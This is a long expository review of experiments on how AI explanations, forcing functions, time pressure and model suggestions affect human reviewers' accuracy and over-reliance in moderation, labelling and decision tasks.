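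When the model's confidence was low, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less than people who always saw evidence only for the model's verdict, as intended. But people with adaptive explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score, on beer reviews (p = 0.31), book reviews (p = 0.28) or LSAT questions (p = 0.87).

Doubting the model more isn't enough to make people more accurate. The model was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so people who overturned more of these verdicts at random would be less accurate. On an LSAT question, people who reject the model's answer also have to choose the right one from the three that remain. Adaptive explanations also give no warning about confident mistakes, such as the one wrong verdict in the high-confidence half of the reviews.

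Better highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When one of the researchers chose convincing phrases by hand for both kinds of review, people were about as accurate as with the automatic highlights. They liked the hand-picked phrases more, though. On beer reviews, 70% of people with the hand-picked adaptive explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

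The LSAT explanations were a harsher test. No software available to the researchers could write reasonable ones, so they adapted explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. When the model was wrong, people therefore saw an argument written to be as presentable as the argument for a right answer. A real model's explanations might sometimes be worse when its answer is wrong, which would give people a clue.

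Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the model. In written comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations, only 17 people described using them to judge the model's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster. People don't always describe their own habits accurately, but the comments fit the accuracy results here and the time that highlights saved in the toxicity experiment.

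### Averages across hundreds of comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments to estimate an average effect. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, the scores of people with AI help had a standard deviation of roughly six percentage points, so a g of 0.5 would be a difference of about three points.

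| Results included | Number | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

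The ranges are 95% intervals. On average, people did clearly better with the AI than without it, but worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Both columns in the third row compare people who had help with people who didn't, and the figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models.

Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone mattered far more than whether the screen showed an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

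The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the pooled data don't test it directly. Another possibility is that people, who made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, moved only part of the way towards the AI's answers. This would reduce accuracy much more when the AI was the better judge than when the person was.

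The averages with and without explanations are nearly identical, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns explanations would provide, because many of the results in the two rows come from different tasks, people and models. If the two groups of results were independent, the difference between their averages could plausibly be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.23, so explanations might have a modest average benefit or harm. The rows do make it unlikely that explanations in general make a losing combination win.

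Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of explainable AI in 2022. Vaccaro and colleagues cite it among work that focuses on whether people do better with AI help than alone, which is a much easier standard to meet than outperforming the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They also found some sign of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, where smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. They found no such sign in the comparison with the better of the two.

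The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments with generative AI didn't measure how the AI performed alone.

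This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that modern written explanations work, because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The paper doesn't report a similar advantage for explanations when the comparison is with the better of the person or the model alone. Lai and Tan's highlights would also have shown a gain over people working alone, because they persuaded people to follow a model that was more accurate than they were.

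The automated method adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers. Its disagreements on full papers came from cases where it couldn't open the text. Errors of this size probably don't explain why both analyses found the same overall pattern in almost entirely different studies.

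### What the averages mix together

An average over such different experiments is little help in predicting results for a particular queue. In the 2024 analysis, sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 results on decision tasks scored by accuracy. Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results in the 22 experiments they surveyed. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, reduced it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

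"Explanation" is an especially broad category that includes both highlighted words and paragraphs of argument, and such differences mattered in the earlier moderation and fact-checking experiments. Averaging results across designs could easily hide the benefit of a useful one if several others were poor.

The type of decision may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone on tasks with two possible answers (−0.53, interval −0.76 to −0.31). On tasks with several categories, there was no clear loss or gain (0.11, interval −0.17 to 0.39). The experiments also differed in many other ways, so the number of possible answers may not be the cause.

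Although many of the models were weak by current standards, the average loss was no smaller with generative AI than with the older systems. Better models should help people do better than they would alone, but they also raise the standard that people with AI have to beat. Better explanations could still help if people's ability to find the remaining errors improves faster than those errors become rare.

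Dividing the work between people and the model may be more promising than explaining every verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which a model estimated how well a person would classify each image and passed on the images where its estimate favored the person. The combination scored 84%, the model alone 75%, and people alone 67%. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few to establish a general advantage. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to the stronger of the person or model alone (p = 0.031), though this finding was also exploratory.

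### When a person has to decide

Whether people outperform the model is the wrong test if the model isn't allowed to decide alone. Lai and Tan give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges shouldn't use its scores to determine whether someone goes to prison. Lai and Tan also argue that a government shouldn't have the authority to block information automatically, even if its software identifies deception better than people do. A platform may similarly promise that a person will decide every appeal over a disabled account.

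Accuracy can also be the wrong measure because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and ten of them wrongly close an account. If each wrongful closure is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the total harm is 90 + 500 = 590. Reviewers who prevent eight of the closures but add 30 ordinary errors reduce the total to 120 + 100 = 220. Most operators would want to keep these reviewers, even though their accuracy is 87.8% and the model's is 90%.

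These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't by themselves justify showing explanations. If a person must decide, the operator should compare reviewers who see the verdict and an explanation with reviewers who see only the verdict. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference in accuracy, though everyone who saw the verdict also saw the model's confidence.

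If a rule requires a human decision to ensure independent judgement, an explanation could even defeat that purpose by making people accept right and wrong verdicts alike. The person would remain formally in charge, but the model would have more control. Bansal and colleagues call this ethically fraught, particularly in medicine and law. They suggest showing the model's verdict only after the person has made a first decision, or explaining it only when the person and the model disagree. Both would protect the reviewer's independence, but they could use up the time that many operators want the model to save.

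## The cost of checking and when explanations reduce over-reliance

Reviewers have little reason to check a verdict if checking takes as long as making the decision themselves. This may be why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, but made no clear difference otherwise.

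### Five studies with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

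Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. People practised with feedback, then solved the test mazes without it.

| What the study varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze difficulty, with and without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, with no clear effect on easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the previous study | Less over-reliance with the path, on medium and hard mazes |
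| How obvious the AI's mistake was, on hard mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | Over-reliance fell to 0% with the most obvious version |
| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, on hard mazes | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus, and less with the path |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for paths than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on easy ones |

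On hard mazes, showing the path reduced over-reliance by 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the paper's statistical model, which appears to be log odds. If so, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them. People were also more accurate overall on hard mazes when they saw the path, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

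The lack of effect on easier mazes is less certain. On easy mazes, the estimated reduction was 0.16, with an interval from −1.68 to 2.17. Vasconcelos and colleagues count this as support for their prediction that explanations wouldn't matter there, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. On medium mazes, where they had predicted a reduction, the estimate was 0.92, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08, so a useful benefit is quite possible.

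Without explanations, people accepted many more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Harder tasks don't always have this effect. In an experiment by Toker and Akgun, cited in Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people used less AI-generated text as tasks required more complex thinking.

The written directions listed every step of the path ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace the steps themselves. In an exploratory comparison, over-reliance was no different with the directions than with no explanation.

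To make mistakes more obvious, the researchers either stopped the path at the wall it crossed or coloured the rest of it blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion, but that is a small sample. Software that could detect when its path crossed a wall could also look for another exit itself.

Even the ordinary path was an unusually good explanation, because it was broken whenever the AI was wrong and intact whenever it was right. Simulating the AI made this possible, but real models' explanations are less dependable. Raees and Papangelis found that seven of the 22 experiments they surveyed used simulated AI.

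### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of solving a task or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. They suggest this could explain why explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants may have found the reviews easy enough to judge without help and the written arguments for the LSAT questions too hard to follow.

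A simple inequality captures the trade-off. A reviewer gains by checking when

q·L > c

Here q is the reviewer's perceived chance that the advice is wrong, L is what they lose by missing an error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a reviewer earns $12 an hour, the rate in most of the maze studies, so each second is worth a third of a cent. If they think the advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a missed error costs them 5 cents, then checking is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 cents on average. That makes a check worthwhile only if it takes 1.5 seconds or less. They should do a 1-second check, which costs 0.33 cents, but skip a 10-second check, which costs 3.3 cents.

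With the same pay and loss, an 8-second check is worthwhile only if the reviewer thinks the chance that the advice is wrong (q) is above 53%. This may help explain why the Snapchat moderators rarely read the cited rule, which would have taken about 8 seconds.

The inequality assumes that checking always finds the error and never makes the reviewer reject good advice. A more realistic version is

q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·L > c

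where d is the share of wrong verdicts that a check exposes and f is the share of right verdicts that it leads the reviewer to overturn. If the 1-second check exposes only half of the errors, it is worth 0.25 cents and no longer pays. It also stops paying if it finds every error but spoils 5% of the right verdicts, because its value falls to 0.275 cents. Even this version leaves out the time needed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. That matters little when the choice is between keeping and removing a post, but someone who spots a broken path still has to solve the maze.

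L is the reviewer's loss, which may be much smaller than the platform's. If a missed error costs the platform 50 cents, the 10-second check is worth 5 cents to the platform and costs it 3.3 cents in wages. The platform would want the reviewer to check, but a reviewer who loses only 5 cents per missed error would have no reason to.

The bonus study is the best evidence that people choose whether to check, because the bonus changed only the reward for being right. A path drawn through a wall, by contrast, might catch the eye of someone who hadn't planned to check. Raising the bonus fiftyfold reduced over-reliance by only 0.93 on the statistical model's scale, while making answers easier to check by adding the path reduced it by 2.47. A bonus can't help much when people check and still miss the error, which may be why Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did badly on the AI's mistakes even when they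 were paid for accuracy.

In the last study, participants could complete a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or also see an explanation and earn less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice until it neared the amount at which participants had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference worth 1.9 cents, or slightly less than six seconds of pay. This shows that people valued the easier explanation more, but it doesn't show that a similar calculation determined when they accepted wrong advice.

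### Cheaper checks and false reassurance

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by lowering c, the cost of checking. It can also increase over-reliance by lowering q, the perceived chance of error, if it reassures people that the advice is right. In the example, an explanation that cuts the check from 10 seconds to 1 makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also lowers q from 10% to 5%, checking is worth only 0.25 cents, which is less than it costs, so the reviewer accepts the advice without checking.

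The harm comes when an explanation reassures people about wrong verdicts too, as GPT-3's arguments about tweets could.

The maze studies mostly measured how explanations change the effort of checking, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions that people could reject, and didn't say how accurate it was. A commercial moderation tool is more likely to come with a name, an accuracy figure and a confidently worded paragraph, all of which could lower q. An equally clear explanation may therefore help less in a real moderation queue than it did in the mazes.

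### Can reviewers verify a moderation decision?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people do better than either they or the model would alone only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it works. Fok and Weld compare the path to the solution of a hard computing problem, which may take a very long time to find but can be checked quickly. Whether the explanation is faithful matters much less for a single decision.

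Even a poor model can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the model's answer in those cases and classify the remaining images themselves, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

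Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answer in five, including the mazes and two question-answering tasks. In all five, people with explanations did better than either people or the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the model's verdict and confidence score was enough to produce this improvement without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

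They classify the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues as one where highlights didn't allow verification. That seems right, since participants had to guess strangers' opinions. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their account applies to toxicity judgments, which often have no single correct answer.

Moderators who apply a written policy are in a better position. Fok and Weld use four conditions, taken from the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, under which one member of a group can demonstrate an answer to the others. The group must share a system of concepts and have enough information to reach the answer. Members who couldn't find the answer themselves must be able to recognise it, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them.

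A moderation policy provides shared concepts for checking a decision, and some posts contain enough information to apply them. If an explanation tags the parts of "immigrants are parasites" that match the rule, a moderator can quickly confirm that the post meets each part of it. But the text of a sarcastic post may not show whether the writer means it. An explanation can make such a decision verifiable only by adding the missing context, much as a quotation from a reliable source can settle a factual claim.

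Verifying that a post breaks a rule is also easier than verifying that it breaks none. One matching rule is enough to justify removal, while leaving the post up means ruling out every rule. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in which people must decide which of three maze exits has the shortest path. Seeing the path to one exit doesn't settle this, so they expect people would need to see the paths to all three. Even a removal may depend on something the explanation leaves out, like the words "Shut up" in the Snapchat post that rejected an insult to women.

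An explanation can also expose bad reasoning without showing whether the decision was right. The match on "tren" shows that the Reddit bot removed the comment for a bad reason, but a moderator still has to read the comment in case it breaks another rule. Checking takes seconds for a short comment and much longer for a video, so finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't always save time.

Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, accepting the model's answer is sensible even in the rare case that it is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person could expect the model to do better, rather than by how the case turned out. By that standard, a reviewer who skips a check that isn't worth the time may be making a good decision, although experiments would record any missed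 error as over-reliance.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. They call them cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine. People had to make a first decision before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

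The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. In two comparison conditions, participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. One of these conditions also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

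| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003), but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Forcing functions also didn't improve accuracy across all questions, which implies that people made less use of the AI when it was right. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without one.

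For the full answer, which also included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a first decision works better than a delay. The experiment also can't show whether explanations reduced over-reliance, because everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation.

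The researchers report that people liked the most effective designs least. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system more performed worse. But average ratings with and without forcing functions didn't differ significantly for preference (3.62 and 3.78 out of 5) or trust (3.72 and 3.91). People did find the forcing functions more complex.

The drop in popularity came from people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They trusted and liked the system less when it had a forcing function, while other people's ratings hardly changed. They also seemed to benefit more. Their over-reliance when choosing ingredients fell from 77% to 57%, while the other group's fell from 50% to 37%, a change that wasn't significant. The researchers worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. That is possible, but the falls of 20 and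 13 points are fairly similar, and both groups picked the right ingredient significantly more often when the AI was wrong.

In the inequality, a forced wait reduces the burden of checking to almost nothing, since the reviewer has nothing else to do, but the employer still pays for the time. A 30-second wait on every post would add more than eight hours per 1,000 posts and raise a Snapchat moderator's average from 18 seconds to as much as 48. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

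### Working against the clock

People under time pressure have less time to check an AI's suggestions. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules. The best medicine scored a full point and a correct but inferior one scored half. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the suggestion, and people could check that symptom against the rules.

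In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without on-screen timers. One timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
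| Advice from the start | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice from the start, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). An earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between working with and without timers, found only a small rise, from 51% to 56%, that could have been chance. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked with a timer kept much the same pace once it was gone, which would have hidden some of the effect.

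Despite the extra over-reliance, people who saw the AI's advice from the start got far more done under time pressure. Their score per puzzle fell by only three points while their speed nearly doubled, so they went from about 36 points an hour to about 65. Asking people for their own answer first reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but they scored only about 50 points an hour. The faster design would be better where errors do little harm, but it could be much worse where the AI's mistakes are serious, such as closing someone's account.

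All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiments don't show whether explanations help or hurt when time is short. The researchers say that advice without explanations has yet to be tested. The shortest average time in the experiments was 41 seconds, more than twice what a Snapchat moderator spends on a post, so even an explanation that people can check in a puzzle like this might take too long to check in a moderation queue.

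Showing AI advice on only some items could make people over-rely on it more. Some participants got advice from the start on a random third of the puzzles, advice after a first answer on another third, and none on the rest. Without timers, they over-relied on the advice they saw from the start more than people who got advice from the start on every puzzle (p = 0.001). This difference disappeared under time pressure. A platform that shows advice and explanations only on difficult posts would therefore need to test whether reviewers trust them more because they are rare.

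Choosing which reviewers to slow down may be as useful as choosing when to do it. People who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Among the half of participants who over-relied most, asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other half did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a platform could ask for a first decision only from reviewers who often accept wrong advice.

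## Reviewing hundreds of labels in a row

Most experiments analyse each decision separately, but Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied on an AI early in a session tended to keep doing so. In a queue, earlier verdicts affect how closely a reviewer looks at the next one. A good model makes few mistakes, and a company may later use the reviewers' decisions to train or grade the model.

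There is little evidence on how explanations affect people who review hundreds of labels in a row, but better evidence on what happens when people check a language model's labels. In one experiment, annotators who saw a model's suggested labels chose those labels about twice as often as annotators who didn't, which made the model look far more accurate.

### The first few verdicts

People seem to form an opinion of a model quickly. Nourani and colleagues found that a good first impression of an AI system led to more over-reliance, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes made people less confident in it (both cited in von Felten and colleagues).

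A reviewer's first impression of a model depends partly on luck. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 35% of reviewers will get no wrong verdicts in their first ten, and about 26% will get two or more.

The inequality for when a check is worth the time shows how this could affect later decisions. Suppose a reviewer initially expects one verdict in ten to be wrong, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed verdicts. After seeing ten more verdicts, they would put the chance of an error at 1 in 20 (5%) if none were wrong, or 3 in 20 (15%) if two were. At $12 an hour and a loss of 5 cents per missed error, they should spend at most 0.75 seconds on a check in the first case and 2.25 seconds in the second.

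A reviewer who stops checking also stops finding errors. After 90 verdicts with no error noticed, the same calculation gives a 1% chance of error, and a check is worth only 0.15 seconds of the reviewer's time. Moderators seldom find out that they were wrong, so little would correct the impression that errors are rare. An explanation that made mistakes obvious at a glance could interrupt this decline in checking, but one that only sounded convincing would speed it up.

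### When a model favours one answer

A queue of flagged posts can show the same verdict hundreds of times in a row. An experiment by von Felten and colleagues comes fairly close to this situation, although it involved medical diagnosis and no explanations. They asked 46 people in the UK whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms that didn't clearly point to any of the three. Each person diagnosed 120 patients, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's verdict.

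The verdicts for half of the patients came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. Those for the other half came from a model trained on about 90% dengue cases, an example of class imbalance. The researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong verdicts from each model, so both appeared equally accurate.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
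| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Both differences were statistically significant. People resisted the dengue-heavy model's mistakes more often, but they also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. The researchers think people noticed the pattern in the verdicts and stopped trusting the model.

The 12% may also partly reflect a mismatch between the instructions and the cases. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but the balanced set contained the diseases in even proportions and the other set contained more dengue. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a dengue verdict, yet this counted as a failure whenever the patient did have dengue.

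The researchers also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing advice, people chose influenza about as often as a cold, even though the instructions said colds were more common. The paper's odds ratios imply that advice from the dengue-heavy model then raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 58%, while advice from the balanced model lowered them by 21%.

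As people worked through the dengue-heavy model's cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its verdict, whereas with the balanced model they became less likely to. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is replicated, a moderator who sees enough of a model's biased verdicts might start making the same mistakes without the model. The finding would also weaken the standard two-step experiment, because a first decision late in a long session would no longer show what the person would have thought without the AI.

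The paper suggests that class imbalance may affect reliance more than explanations do. That claim is based on a comparison with earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, which is much weaker evidence than testing both factors in the same experiment.

### Why rare mistakes get through

Half of the verdicts in the diagnosis experiment were wrong, so it can't show what happens when errors are rare. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Most of these experiments didn't include a written explanation to assess, so they don't show whether explanations would help.

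The formula that Benk and Miller used for word puzzles helps explain why rarity matters. In a review queue, H is the share of wrong verdicts that a reviewer catches and F is the share of right verdicts they overturn. Their ability to tell the two apart is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F). If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and a share π of verdicts are wrong, the most accurate threshold of evidence for overturning a verdict is

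c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the best threshold gives these results:

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

This reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows. They miss more errors in the last row because most of their suspicions about a 98% accurate model would be false alarms. Real reviewers won't adjust this precisely, and tiredness could make them miss more errors, but even a perfectly alert reviewer who wanted to maximise accuracy would let most rare errors through.

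Experiments with many planted errors therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in a live queue. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an error does nine times as much harm as overturning a correct verdict, the reviewer with a 90% accurate model should use the same threshold as in the first row and catch 84% of the errors. An operator could encourage this by telling reviewers which mistakes matter most, without changing the model or its explanations.

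No experiment appears to have varied how rare a moderation model's errors are both with and without explanations. No study appears to have followed people using explanations through full shifts or over weeks. In the 2,400-post study of Snapchat moderators, each person worked with tags for about four hours, but one explanation in five was wrong, and the main results were averages over all of that work.

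### Checking a language model's labels

Data labelling offers more direct evidence about explanations. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model labelled texts and explained each label. A second model then estimated which labels were most likely to be wrong, and people relabelled those texts.

The verifier used 70 features of the text, seven of the label and 73 of the explanation. It found wrong labels more accurately than a common method based on the language model's own probabilities. Software may therefore be able to use explanations to spot wrong labels, even though Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the verifier also used features of the text, so the explanations may not have contributed much to its accuracy.

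The researchers then compared people who relabelled texts with no help, with the model's label, or with both its label and its explanation. One task was to decide how two sentences were logically related, such as whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The other was to identify the stance a text took on an issue. Megagon Labs, which developed the system, reports that people were most accurate on the sentence pairs when they saw both the label and the explanation, but it found no significant differences on the stance task.

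When the model was right, seeing its label made people more accurate, and adding the explanation made them more accurate still. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no further difference. The explanation therefore raised r in the accuracy formula without lowering s, a better result than in most of the fact-checking experiments.

This is still a poor argument for showing explanations on every doubtful label. A good verifier sends people the labels most likely to be wrong, and people reviewed wrong labels most accurately when they saw neither the label nor an explanation. If the verifier is good enough, hiding both could make reviewers more accurate.

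### How far suggestions move subjective labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied labels that are open to interpretation. They had 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccine decisions in New York, and mark the themes in each one. For the New York excerpts, workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Each person labelled about 20 excerpts, and five people labelled each excerpt.

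One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by a language model, without any explanation. Some saw these as a list of tags under the excerpt, some as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and some as answers already highlighted on the form.

The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also chose for the New York excerpts:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
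|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was most common with highlighted answers, at 38%. Five people who see the same suggestion are no longer giving independent opinions, but a team that treats agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would still have seen this as a good result.

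Suggestions also changed which themes seemed important. Without them, "Basing decisions on data" applied to four of the 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's list of tags, it applied to 19, which tied it for second among personal reasons for getting vaccinated. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

In the New York experiments, people who were given suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better, but they did no better on test questions about clear-cut excerpts. Overall, people failed these questions 11.6% of the time. Each person answered only two, so the test would have revealed serious inattention but not a subtle loss of understanding.

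Suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators spent 54.3 seconds on an excerpt without help, about 78 seconds with a list of tags, and 66.2 seconds with highlighted answers. Everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate their quality, which probably explains some of the delay. But in a much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to mark emotions in short texts when they no longer had a model's labels to correct. They worked on 40 texts and were told to answer intuitively, so accepting or changing a label may have been much easier than weighing 20 themes against a long excerpt.

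### Anchoring or useful reminders?

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. But with 20 labels to consider, annotators without suggestions could easily have overlooked some that applied, and suggestions would have reminded them.

There is evidence that such reminders can be useful. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in more than 10,000 pieces of text, and a language model found some they had missed. One was the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which suggests the speaker is a vegetarian.

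Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label one dataset unaided and then correct a language model's labels on another. Agreement between the annotators rose sharply in the second round, and the mix of labels changed. The model's labels showed no similar change between the datasets, so the difference in texts probably doesn't explain these results. Practice could still have brought the annotators closer together.

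The New York experiment could further separate the two explanations, because another group saw suggestions from a Llama model instead of GPT-4. The two groups should have ended up with similar labels if suggestions mainly remind people of labels they overlooked. If people instead anchor on whatever they see, each group's labels should have moved towards its model's suggestions, especially where the models disagreed. Showing people random suggestions would also be a good test, as it was for highlights and tags.

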